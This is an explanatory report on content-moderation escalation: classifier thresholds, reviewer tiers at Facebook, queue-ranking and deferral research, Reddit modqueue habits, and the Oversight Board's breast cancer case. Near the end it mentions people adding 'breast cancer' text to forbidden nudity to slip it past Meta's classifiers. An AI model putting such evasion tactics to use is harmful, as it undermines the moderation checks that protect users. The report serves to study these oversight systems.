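# Content moderation escalation queues as a precedent for conflicts between written policy and classifiers

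## Written rules, classifiers and human reviewers

Content moderation means screening what people post on an online platform and removing, hiding or demoting posts that break the platform's rules. The largest platforms do most of it with machine-learning models and keep human reviewers for a small share of cases. The models regularly take down posts that the rules allow and leave up posts that the rules forbid. For more than a decade, platforms have been building procedures to send some of these cases to people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best documented procedures, partly because it funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, that reviews its decisions on individual posts, advises on its policies and publishes much of what it learns.

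### From a page of rules to a score

A platform's policy is its written rules on what people may post, including any exceptions. Facebook's first moderators had about a page of rules listing things to delete, and a working principle that they should also delete whatever gave them a bad feeling. In 2009 Dave Willner, who worked on the company's moderation, drafted most of a replacement of roughly 15,000 words. He objected to the old instructions because forty people told to delete racist speech will not agree on what is racist. The new rules were based on features that a reviewer could point to in the post. As a comparison, Willner said that anyone can delete photos of orange hats, but nobody can consistently apply an order to delete photos of ugly clothes.

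Facebook treated threats the same way. Jud Hoffman, then its global policy manager, and his team settled on four details: time, place, method and target. Facebook removed any post that specified at least three of them.

A classifier is a trained model that estimates the probability that a post violates a given policy (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, 2025), usually as a score from 0 to 1. Acting on the score is a separate step. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and another system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

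That second step depends on thresholds, the scores at which the platform changes what it does. With one threshold, the platform can only remove a post or leave it up. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyze a system with two thresholds. The system leaves a post alone if its score is below the lower threshold, acts if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a person.

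A hypothetical platform uses Hoffman's test for threats, with classifier thresholds of 0.20 and 0.95. A user writes to a friend, "Sam, if you spoil the finale I will kill you." The post has a target but no time, place or method, so the policy allows it. The classifier's training data contained many real threats with the words "I will kill you", and it gives the post a score of 0.62. That score is between the thresholds, so the post joins the review queue, the ranked list of posts waiting for a human decision. A reviewer finds only one of the four details and leaves the post up. If the user had typed the same sentence in capitals, the score might have been 0.97, and the platform would have removed the post without human review.

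The value of the middle band is easier to see across many posts. Suppose, as Muric and Minton do, that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers make no mistakes. Calibrated means that about 620 of every 1,000 posts with a score of 0.62 break the rule. A platform with no reviewers would make the fewest errors by removing every post that scores above 0.5.

| Score | Posts per 1,000 that break the rule | Best automatic decision | Errors that review would prevent |
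|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 80 | Leave up | 80 |
| 0.62 | 620 | Remove | 380 |
| 0.97 | 970 | Remove | 30 |

Reviewing a post with score *p* prevents an error with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5. A platform that can review only a fixed number of posts, and cares only about the total number of errors, should review those with scores closest to 0.5. The invented platform's thresholds are lopsided because it treats a wrongful removal as worse than a miss. Real platforms make this choice too, and revise it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change alters what stays on the platform even if the written policy stays the same.

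### Three kinds of conflict

A policy-classifier conflict occurs when the classifier's output and a correct reading of the policy point to different outcomes. The finale post in capitals is a false positive, or over-enforcement, which means enforcement against a post that the policy allows. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes one of the Board's earliest cases, also a false positive, in which a nudity classifier removed a breast cancer awareness post that Meta's rules expressly permitted.

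Slurs regularly cause false positives because people sometimes use a slur about their own group without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which hate speech classifiers relied too heavily on the presence of a term and too little on the context of its use. Some of that context, such as who the speaker is, may not be in the text, so a score computed from the words alone cannot reflect it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), people's views on whether a post with a reclaimed slur should be flagged as hate speech varied with the group they assumed its author belonged to. The study compared those views with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates text for toxicity, and found gaps whose size varied by slur.

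A false negative, also known as under-enforcement, is a post that breaks the policy and stays up. An example on the invented platform could be "Sam. Friday at six, the car park behind the gym. Tell your mother not to wait up." It has a target, a time and a place, so it breaks the policy under Hoffman's test, but it contains no violent word and scores 0.08. The Oversight Board reviewed a real example from Poland, in which a Facebook user posted an image of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with a text about curtains that hang themselves and a reference to spring cleaning. The user's profile included an admission of transphobia. Meta's automated systems did not detect any of these clues, and the Board overturned the company's decision to leave the post up.

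Reducing either false alarms or missed violations can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as moderators, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Two models flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, the one with few false alarms, did not.

An exception conflict arises when the ordinary rule and the classifier agree, but an exception or the rule's purpose supports the opposite decision. Suppose a user writes: "Sam, spoil the finale and I'm coming to your flat on Friday with a frying pan." The post contains all four details, and the classifier returns 0.97. Read literally, the test requires removal, even though its purpose is to prevent violence and the post is a joke about television. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in 2022, describes two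 exceptions Meta has for such situations: a newsworthiness allowance, which keeps up rule-breaking posts that serve the public interest, and a "spirit of the policy" allowance, for posts that violate a rule's letter but not its intent. Sometimes the written exceptions are too narrow. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* reports that in 2026 the Board reviewed posts that shared videos of sexual harassment on public transportation in India and Brazil to condemn it, and concluded that Meta should expand its exceptions for awareness-raising content.

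Any reviewer with the ordinary rulebook can correct a false positive, but only someone with permission to set the ordinary rule aside can resolve an exception conflict.

Borderline posts may have no correct reading, though all of the above assumes that one exists. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of cases that divided Reddit moderators, draws on work holding that disagreement over labels is often inherent in the material. For such posts, whether a decision counts as an "error" depends partly on whose reading the platform has chosen to accept.

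### What a confidence threshold can catch

Two thresholds catch the false positives and false negatives the classifier is unsure about, but they miss its confident errors because the platform uses confidence to decide which posts people review. The system treats the car park post, at 0.08, like any harmless post with the same score. In Muric and Minton's model, by definition, every remaining false positive scores above the upper threshold and every remaining false negative scores below the lower one. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, and points out that methods searching for low confidence will not discover them.

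The number of confident errors depends on calibration, and the evidence on calibration is discouraging. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a model on 142,658 comments without first training it on labels from the same source. Where the model reported a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, the average among human raters was 0.49. A platform with an upper threshold of 0.95 would have removed those comments without human review. Rescaling the scores reduced the average gap on natural traffic from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still large. A good result for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that confidence was useful for selecting cases for review with one model, Jev, but less reliable with another, Laya.

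Exception conflicts are less likely to reach human reviewers. The score estimates whether a post breaks the rule, and the frying-pan post does break it. A better classifier would give the post a higher score, moving it further from the range that people review.

Some researchers have tried other triggers for escalation. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) runs the same content through the system twice, once in plain English and once in a mixture of languages, and sends it to a person if the two versions are treated differently. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether disagreement among automated agents predicts disagreement among human annotators. Either signal could expose an error that a single confident score hides, but not one that the system makes on both versions of the content or that all the agents share.

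Users can object, but there is no guarantee that a person will review the objection. Meta says that when its technology can analyze a reported post, it automatically decides whether to act on the report. Quartz reported a case in which a classifier score determined both the removal of a post and the rejection of the user's appeal.

### Tiers of reviewers, and who may use judgment

Facebook organized its human reviewers into tiers with different training, powers and workloads. In interviews in 2016, moderators and managers described three tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. Tier 3 reviewers, often employed by outsourcing firms, did most of the daily work, typically from call centers in countries such as the Philippines, India, Ireland and Mexico. Their queue held lower-priority reports, such as those of nudity or insults. Supervisors and experienced specialists in Tier 2 handled urgent material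 such as imminent threats and suicide. Tier 1 was mostly lawyers and policy staff at headquarters.

Escalation means passing a case to a reviewer or team with more authority or context. At Facebook, a report could be escalated because of its subject or because a Tier 3 worker had doubts. The company also gave the same post to several Tier 3 workers and sent it to Tier 2 if their answers differed. Tier 2 also rechecked random samples of Tier 3 decisions. Of these mechanisms, only random sampling can find an error that nobody suspects.

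The arrangement continued after the labels fell out of use. The November 2024 version of Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers with relevant language and subject expertise who can escalate to specialists in operations or content policy. Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) lists who reviews content under cross-check, the company's program of extra review for selected accounts and posts: contract reviewers, a "markets team" with regional expertise, an Early Response team with deeper policy expertise and, rarely, company leadership. In a case that reached the Oversight Board in 2024, Meta's automated systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and policy and subject experts then decided that it did not. The Board agreed with the experts.

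The higher tiers may also apply rules that the lower ones may not. These escalation-only rules and exceptions are reserved for specialist teams on the ground that enforcing them takes additional information or context. One example is Meta's ban on certain violent threats against law enforcement officials. Meta's newsworthiness and spirit-of-the-policy allowances are also escalation-only, so a front-line reviewer who recognizes that the frying-pan post is a joke still cannot keep it up.

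Platforms withhold this discretion mainly to keep decisions consistent, and Facebook saw early on what can happen when they allow it. Around 2010 it trained a group of moderators in India on a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman recalled, the group was taking down pictures of open-mouthed kissing. Precise rules are also faster to apply and teach, which matters to a company that hires thousands of reviewers through contractors in many countries. But they cover some posts they should not and miss others, and the reviewers who see most of the posts cannot correct these errors.

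### One million errors a day

Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board calculated that 99% accuracy, a figure assumed for illustration rather than measured, would mean one million mistakes a day. Even 99.9% accuracy would mean 100,000.

Nobody knows in advance which million they are. At one minute per decision, checking all 100 million would take about 208,000 people working eight-hour days, so any platform of this size has to choose which decisions a person sees. At the time of the Board's inquiry, about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for enforcement went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply the escalation-only rules. If that share refers to the same 100 million, it is about 10,000 posts a day. The Board called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies apply to all users when so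 few posts reach anyone who can apply them in full.

AI systems that combine explicit rules with learned judgment, and refer conflicts between the two to people, face the same problem of choosing which cases to refer, but with less information. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes an approach in which a platform writes its policy directly into a language model's instructions and human moderators oversee the results. Because one model handles both the rule and the judgment, there is no separate enforcement step at which an outsider could see them diverge. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that what looks like a hard rule in a prompt is in practice one more instruction in a hierarchy that may not be aligned with it. Designers who want people to settle the resulting conflicts need a trigger that does not depend on the model's own uncertainty, and they have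 to decide whether reviewers may depart from the wording of the rule.

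## Facebook's review queue: ranking, routing and delay

A post that joins a review queue may never reach a reviewer. Someone with the right language and training has to be free, with no more urgent post to review first. In *QUEST* (2021), Makhijani, Shah and four other data scientists at Facebook described how the company was managing this. They built QUEST, a simulator, to test changes to the queues. Trials on the live system were hard to interpret because one reviewer may serve several queues, so a change to one queue affects the others.

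### From a report to a reviewer

Each job in Facebook's review queue is a task to review one piece of content. The system creates a job when a user reports something or a classifier flags it. It can also create jobs from an existing one. For example, if a user reports a whole page, the system may create separate jobs for individual posts on that page. If two users report the same post at different times, the system creates two jobs.

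The invented platform's classifier gave the car park post ("Sam. Friday at six, the car park behind the gym.") a score of 0.08, so it never joined the queue. If Sam reports it, the report creates a job despite the low score. The system uses the job's format (text), language (English), market (the region the post comes from) and suspected violation (a threat) to put it in a queue with similar jobs, for example suspected threats in English from Britain.

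Facebook assigned each reviewer a set of skills, which determined the jobs that person could work on. A reviewer who opened a job could mark the post harmless, take enforcement action or pass the job to someone else. If nobody on the queue had the skills for a job, such as the right language, the system transferred it to another queue. Every transfer added to the turnaround time, which ran from when a job entered a queue to the final decision.

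A queue can also go without reviewers because the people with the skills to work on it are busy with other queues. Facebook grouped its queues into segments by features such as severity. When a reviewer became free, the system chose a segment, then a queue within it, then a job. For example, if a queue of Polish hate speech depends on reviewers who also read English, and an English queue ranks above it, the Polish posts wait when there are many English posts to review. Makhijani and colleagues call such a queue "starved".

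A platform can keep its lower queues from going unreviewed by reserving a share of reviewers' time for them. The QUEST team simulated a market with 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable jobs. They compared a strict ranking of the segments with a scheme that gave B 40% of reviewers' requests for work and A and C the other 60%. The strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but the reserved shares prevented more when there were more reviewers. So a platform that is short of reviewers and judges its queues by harm prevented has a reason to leave the lower ones unreviewed.

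### What the ranking leaves until last

The measure in that comparison was review value, the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents relative to its cost and effort. A simple version depends on how many views the post is likely to get, how severe the violation is and how long the review will take. The first two have to be predictions because views keep changing while the job waits and nobody knows the severity until someone reviews the post.

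*QUEST* gives no exact formula for review value. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking rule that it traces to *QUEST*, which Gocmen also co-wrote. The rule multiplies a post's predicted remaining views by the probability that the post breaks the policy. The invented example below combines that product with severity, on a scale from 1 to 10, and divides by the review time in minutes.

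| Job in the threats queue | Probability of violation | Predicted views | Severity | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a referee on a fan page | 0.60 | 40,000 | 5 | 1 | 120,000 |
| The joke about spoiling the finale | 0.62 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 620 |
| Long video with a possible threat in it | 0.50 | 3,000 | 5 | 25 | 300 |
| The car park post | 0.08 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 24 |

The real threat ranks last, well behind the joke. The classifier's mistakenly low score first kept the post out of the queue, and after Sam reported it, the same score put it at the bottom. Correcting the score to 0.95 would raise the post's value only to 285, still below the video's, because so few people will see the post. Sam is one of them, but his view is only one of the thirty in the formula, which has no term for the threat being set for Friday.

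Such a ranking generally puts posts last if they have small audiences, take a long time to judge or are posts that the classifier misclassifies as safe. Moving all threats into a higher segment would get them reviewed sooner as a group but would not change their order within that group.

Wrongful removals fare even worse, because a post that has been taken down will get no more views. Gocmen and colleagues design the review system to minimize views of posts that break the rules, and restoring a permitted post doesn't reduce that total. Meta, YouTube and Snapchat publish a measure of this kind. If a platform also wants reviewers to correct wrongful removals, it needs a second measure or a separate queue for them.

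Facebook's data scientists did consider rankings in which waiting counts. For reports that need a very fast decision, they simulated the formula

p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

where p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the job will lead to an escalation, commit(t) grows with the time the job has waited, and α sets how much waiting matters. If commit(t) is simply the number of hours and α is 0.1, a job with an escalation probability of 0.05 has a priority of 0.85 after eight hours and overtakes a new job with a probability of 0.80. In the simulation, raising α meant that fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the jobs that did escalate waited longer.

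They also tested a formula that raised the priority of widely seen posts about civic matters, health or COVID. With a weight of 4 on these topics, the share of such posts that reviewers checked rose by at least half of the possible gain, while the share checked among all widely seen posts fell modestly. Choosing the weight is a policy decision, but it is not in the rules that users can read.

### Three percent more work, seven times the wait

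One of the uses of QUEST was to check whether a site had enough reviewers. In the paper's example, reviewers in Texas work on queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines share queues B and C. Someone proposes moving queue B to Texas, perhaps because of time zones. The simulation gave these results:

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilization | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
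| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The work grows by about 3%, and the average turnaround rises from about three minutes to more than 22 minutes, even though Texas still has enough hours for all the work.

The simplest model of a queue explains most of this. It has one server, and jobs arrive at random and take a random time to finish. The average time that a job spends in the system, including the review itself, is

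W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of jobs that the server can finish per hour and λ is the number that arrive. If the server can finish 60 jobs an hour and 50 arrive, the average job takes a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. If 59 arrive, it takes an hour. Jobs come in bunches, and the server clears a bunch only in the time left over from the ordinary flow. A quiet half hour earlier in the day doesn't help, because nobody can save it up.

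Delay therefore depends on the gap between capacity and work, not on the percentage of time in use. The move to Texas cuts the gap from 59 hours to 7. If the average job takes as long as before, the formula predicts that delay will increase by a factor of 59/7, or about 8.4. In the simulation, it increased by a factor of 7.1. The two results are close, considering that the formula assumes a single server while the simulator included many reviewers with different schedules and skills.

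The turnaround times are the simulator's output, not a record of how long posts waited at Facebook. The reviewer hours and hours of work in the table are based on historical data, according to its caption. Makhijani and colleagues warn that their plots come from simulated data and show only the direction of an effect, and that the numbers on the vertical axes are obscured to protect company information.

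Even so, the move would leave little time for more careful decisions. If each review took 1% longer, the work would come to about 1,670 hours, more than the 1,660 available, and the queue would keep growing. Reading the thread around a post or looking up an exception can easily take that much extra time. To restore the original delay without rushing reviewers, Texas would need about 52 more reviewer hours, or 3% more staff. It would be cheaper to make reviewers decide faster, for example with quotas.

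### When reviewers cannot keep up

The formula applies only if μ is larger than λ. When more jobs arrive than reviewers can finish, there is no stable average wait. A backlog builds up, as it did in Meta's cross-check program, and jobs leave it when someone reviews them or when the posts have lost their audience. Gocmen and colleagues treat this as the normal state of content moderation. *QUEST* had already noted that Facebook's arrival rates did not match its capacity. In an overloaded system, the ranking therefore determines which posts human reviewers ever see.

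Gocmen's team argues that the usual rankings waste some of this scarce time, and gives a small example. Each period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can check one post. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos stop attracting views, and the other half go viral and do 6 units per period for four more periods. No one can tell the two kinds of video apart when they arrive.

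Ranking by current harm puts the new video first, since it does 3 units of harm and the text does 2. Ranking by expected total harm also puts it first, since the average video would do 15 units and the text 10. Either way, the reviewer checks every video and no texts, and harm averages 10 units per period. Leaving each video for one period and then reviewing it only if it has gone viral works better. Every video then does 3 units of harm, but the reviewer is free to check a new text in half of the periods, and average harm falls to 8 units per period.

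A practical ranking based on this idea was tested on the real view histories of YouTube videos, with randomly generated probabilities of violation. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rankings to prevent the same number of views of violating posts. Much of the saving comes from skipping posts that lose their audience, which is efficient if harm is proportional to views but doesn't help Sam.

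### Letting congestion decide what joins the queue

A platform can also change which posts join an overloaded queue, since reordering the queue does not shorten it. Under the fixed thresholds of the previous section, every post that scores between 0.20 and 0.95 joins the queue, however long it is. Many of these posts wait on busy days until few people are still viewing them. The platform also removes posts that score 0.96 without review, even on quiet nights when reviewers are idle.

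In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024, revised 2025), Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes queue length into account. In their model, posts of different types arrive over time. A type stands for everything the classifier can observe about a post, so two posts of the same type may differ in ways that only a person would notice. The system first leaves the post up or takes it down based on the average harm of its type, then decides whether to admit it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the system chooses which waiting post to send them.

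The rule admits a new post of type k at time t if

β · r_k · ℓ_k ≥ Q_k(t)

Here r_k is the expected loss per period, from both false negatives and false positives, if the classifier's decision stands. The lifetime ℓ_k is the number of periods during which people would view the post, so r_k · ℓ_k is the total loss that a prompt review could avoid. Q_k(t) is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and represents the delay that one more post would impose on others. The constant β puts the two sides on the same scale. It is set to 1/√(K · ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

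Suppose there are three types of post, each with a lifetime of 300 periods, so β is 1/√900, or 1/30. A wrong decision of either kind causes a loss of 1 per period. The loss r_k is then the smaller of the share that breaks the rule and the share that does not, the same quantity used to measure the value of a review in the previous section.

| Share of the type that breaks the rule | r_k | r_k · ℓ_k | β · r_k · ℓ_k | Admit a new post if |
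|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 114 | 3.8 | at most 3 of its type are waiting |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 24 | 0.8 | none of its type are waiting |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 9 | 0.3 | none of its type are waiting |

Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule sometimes admits posts even when the classifier's confidence is high. The car park post, in the 0.08 row, could reach a reviewer without a report from Sam, though it might have to wait for a quiet period. The method schedules the type of post with the longest queue first, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can handle each type, so a single post with a score of 0.08 or 0.97 waits while several borderline posts are ahead of it.

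The rule also considers how much posts of the same type differ. A type may look clearly harmful on average and still contain many harmless posts. Reviewing posts of that type can prevent more errors than reviewing a type that is borderline on average but whose posts are very similar.

The paper's guarantees concern regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealized benchmark with the same reviewing capacity. Lykouris and Weng consider a case where one post arrives per period and a review takes two periods on average. If the classifier decides everything, or if every post goes to a person, regret grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. A fixed threshold can do as badly as having no reviewers, because in the worst case every post falls outside the range it admits for review. Under the new rule, the bound on regret grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime. If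 posts lived 100 times as long, the regret of the simple policies would be 100 times as large, and the bound for the new rule about 10 times as large. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no policy with fixed, non-random rules can improve on the square root in every case.

These results describe worst-case growth and don't give an error rate for any real platform. In a 500,000-period simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two, the rule's regret stayed close to zero. The alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing but not to the number of posts waiting.

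All of this assumes that reviewers see the true answer. The paper leaves imperfect reviewers for future work, but the assumption affects what its rule recommends. If reviewers get 5% of posts wrong, sending them the 0.62 posts still cuts the error rate from 38% to 5%, but sending them the 0.97 posts raises it from 3% to 5%. Checking confident decisions in quiet periods therefore makes sense only if reviewers are more reliable than the classifier on those posts and have the power to correct the errors they find. A front-line reviewer who has to remove the frying-pan joke returns the wrong answer, and the model records it as the truth.

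Reviewers may adjust to congestion even if the software does not. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check the output of an AI system while other tasks wait behind it. When the team is busier, each minute of checking delays more work, so reviewers need a stronger reason to check anything. They check more readily when a missed error would have serious consequences or when checking is good at catching errors. If reviewers behave this way, scrutiny can fall on busy days even when a platform's written procedure stays the same.

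### The classifier learns only from what people review

Reviewers' decisions also train the classifier. Because a post that no one reviews produces no label, the classifier learns only from posts that earlier versions of the system sent to reviewers, which is known as selective sampling. If posts like Sam's always score 0.08 and never reach a reviewer, the training data will contain no examples that could correct the score.

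Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails badly. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The system already has enough data on texts but has never seen a review of a video. Texts have a lifetime 96 times as long, so reviewing one prevents more harm, and the queue of texts is always longer. The system uses a common method for learning under uncertainty, which assumes that reviewing each type is as valuable as the evidence allows. Even so, it is almost certain to choose texts every time, so no reviewer ever sees a video. Without any labels for videos, the system's estimate of their average harm stays at zero, and it leaves all of them up.

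Each of those choices is reasonable on its own, because at any moment a text post is the better use of a reviewer's time. But the calculation leaves out how much a label on one video would improve decisions on all later videos. The proposed remedy is a second queue used only for learning. A post can enter it if the system cannot yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before anything else. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the version with the extra queue soon learned that videos were mostly harmful, while without it, no videos were reviewed.

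The learning queue corrects errors about whole types of post but does not find the exceptions within a type. Once the system has a confident estimate that a type is harmful on average, it stops sending posts of that type to the learning queue. In a type scored 0.97, it still removes the 3% of posts that are harmless. Finding those posts requires continued sampling from types that already have confident estimates. *QUEST* describes a version of this, in which Facebook simulated sending reviewers a share of the content its classifiers had identified. Larger shares led to fewer mistakes about which posts broke the rules, but each sampled post takes up reviewer time that the main queue also needs.

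### Moderators who choose their own order

On Reddit, volunteers do most of this work, and no formula assigns it to them. Each community, or subreddit, has its own rules and moderators. Reported posts go into a shared list called the modqueue, along with posts held back by Reddit's spam detection or by AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against patterns the moderators set. Moderators can take the items in any order.

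Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators, who together reported moderating 408 subreddits. The researchers found 1,646 English-language communities with at least 500 members, two human moderators and a reasonable level of discussion. They had written to 1,400 of them when they stopped recruiting in April 2025, because an unrelated study conducted on Reddit without the community's consent had caused widespread distrust of researchers.

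All but four of the respondents used the modqueue, and 56 worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the oldest items because that seemed fairest, or to avoid keeping legitimate posts waiting. Others started with the newest, where conversations were still going on. Several put reports from people ahead of anything a filter had caught, while others did the reverse to release posts the filter had held by mistake. One moderator advised newcomers to put human reports first, but then described starting with a list that included filtered posts.

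A wrongly filtered post is more likely to be reviewed here than under a ranking by views, because a moderator who starts with the oldest item will reach it even if nobody has seen it. The modqueue is the only place where moderators can systematically review what AutoModerator has held back, and many respondents used it mainly for that purpose. Some also looked for patterns across posts, which a ranking of single posts would not show. The moderator who supplied the paper's title compared reports to smoke alarms, and a cluster of reports to a bigger fire.

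The moderators also spent time on work that a platform focused on turnaround might try to eliminate. More than 84% said they at least sometimes left the queue while reviewing a report to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation, the user's history or how the team had handled similar cases. One moderator of a subreddit about books searched the web to check whether a cover belonged to a real book. Reddit had added panels that show some of this context next to the queue, but moderators who used the new version still went elsewhere for it.

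When moderators choose which reports to review, two can end up working on the same one at the same time. Nearly three-quarters of the moderators (74.5%) had experienced such a collision. Most said collisions were rare or occasional, but some moderators of large subreddits found them a frequent annoyance. One said that duplicate reviews wasted time because the team almost always had a backlog. Some moderators avoided collisions by starting from the middle or the far end of the list.

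The survey shows the range of moderators' habits better than it shows how common each one is. The researchers had no records of what respondents did in the queue, and they may have described good practice instead of their own. The survey also did not test whether any of these orders leads to better decisions.

Reddit's moderators also escalate cases informally. When asked directly, 58% said they consulted colleagues while reviewing reports, and 38% said they did not. Some skipped cases they felt unsure about and left them for someone more experienced. One explained that it was better to wait than to act too fast and regret it. Some left a note for the team when they skipped a case, but others mentioned only skipping it. Without a note, the next moderator can't tell a case that others have skipped from one that nobody has opened.

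## Two wrongful removals: a breast cancer post and a police cartoon

The queues described so far hold posts awaiting a decision, but platforms also remove many posts without human review and rely on appeals to correct mistakes. The Oversight Board examined two such removals, in decisions of January 2021 and September 2022. In both cases, Meta's written rules allowed the post, an automated system removed it, the user appealed, and Meta restored it only after the Board selected the case.

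### A nudity classifier and a written exception

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the post, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

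Facebook, as the company was then called, had two sets of written rules for Instagram. Its Community Standards banned uncovered female nipples but listed "breast cancer awareness" among the exceptions. Instagram's Community Guidelines listed only mastectomy scars and breastfeeding as exceptions. The Standards took precedence, but the company had not told Instagram users so, and its removal notice quoted the Guidelines. A user reading the notice would have concluded that the rules forbade the post.

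The exception was in the public rulebook, so a front-line reviewer could have applied it. It is unclear whether one ever saw the post. The user appealed, but Facebook had said publicly that people did not review every appeal and that the pandemic had reduced its capacity to offer appeals. The company told the Board that it didn't matter whether a person had reviewed the post, and asked the Board to judge the outcome of enforcement, not the method.

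Facebook learned of its mistake when the Board selected the case. It restored the post in early December and then asked the Board to drop the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide. The Board's charter lets people request a review when they disagree with the outcome of Facebook's decision and have exhausted their appeals. Facebook now agreed with the user, so it believed the requirement of disagreement was no longer met.

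The Board replied that the charter requires disagreement only when the user runs out of internal appeals. On Facebook's reading, the company could close any case by correcting the error the Board had just pointed out, and the Board would become one more stage of Facebook's own appeals process. The restoration had also come too late to help the user, because the campaign had ended in October. A decision could also affect other posts, because Facebook had promised in *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) to review "identical content with parallel context" and to act on it where it had the capacity.

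In 2022 Meta conceded that its original decision had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024) notes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. Because the Board chooses its cases, this isn't an estimate of Meta's error rate. But under Facebook's reading of the charter, the company could have ended all 32 cases by restoring or removing a post, without having to explain what had gone wrong.

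### What changed in detection and review

The Board asked Facebook to improve its detection of text on images, tell users when it had used automation to act against them, and let them appeal automated nudity removals to a person. It also asked Facebook to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish how many such removals human reviewers later reversed. Facebook rewrote the Instagram Guidelines to include breast cancer awareness.

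Meta and the Board disagreed about why the classifier had failed. The Board thought it had not recognized the words "Breast Cancer", which were on the picture in Portuguese. Meta denied this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, saying its models already took such text into account. It said Facebook could not exempt every image with the words "breast cancer" because some people added them to forbidden nudity to get it past the models. Meta also said that genuine awareness posts were rare compared with forbidden nudity, so the models had few examples to learn from.

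In July 2021 Meta deployed better detection of breast cancer context in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in February and March 2023, this helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. Sending them to review is sensible because words about breast cancer are a good reason to have a person look at a post, even though they can't settle whether it falls under the exception. If someone adds those words to a post with forbidden nudity, the post still has to pass human review.

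The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives a second figure of 1,000 additional posts between March 21 and April 18, 2023. That is about 35 a day, compared with more than 80 a day in the other count, although the periods overlap by a week. Both figures count all the posts sent to reviewers, including any the reviewers removed. If reviewers left up 90% of the 2,500, the change prevented 2,250 wrongful removals in a month, but if they left up only 10%, it prevented 250 and the other 2,250 reviews confirmed the classifier's decision. Douek makes the general point that more human review is not a benefit in itself.

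Meta continued to make such errors. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* describes an animated video on breast self-examination that a user posted in April 2014 and Meta removed nine years later. In October and November 2024, fifteen users in eleven countries posted awareness material that Meta wrongly removed, including drawings of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars. In 2026 the Oversight Board recorded the removal of an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, which Meta restored behind a warning screen. Because users must exhaust Meta's internal appeals before going to the Board, these cases show that clear mistakes were still getting through those appeals, though not whether errors had become rarer.

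Meta declined to guarantee a human appeal. It said reviewers already handled most appeals and would handle any appeal over nudity unless capacity was short. European Union law has since set its own requirements for human involvement in complaints. Meta said it was already doing the audit work, but it published nothing to demonstrate this, and in 2025 the Board considered the audit recommendation unaddressed.

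### How a bank repeats one decision

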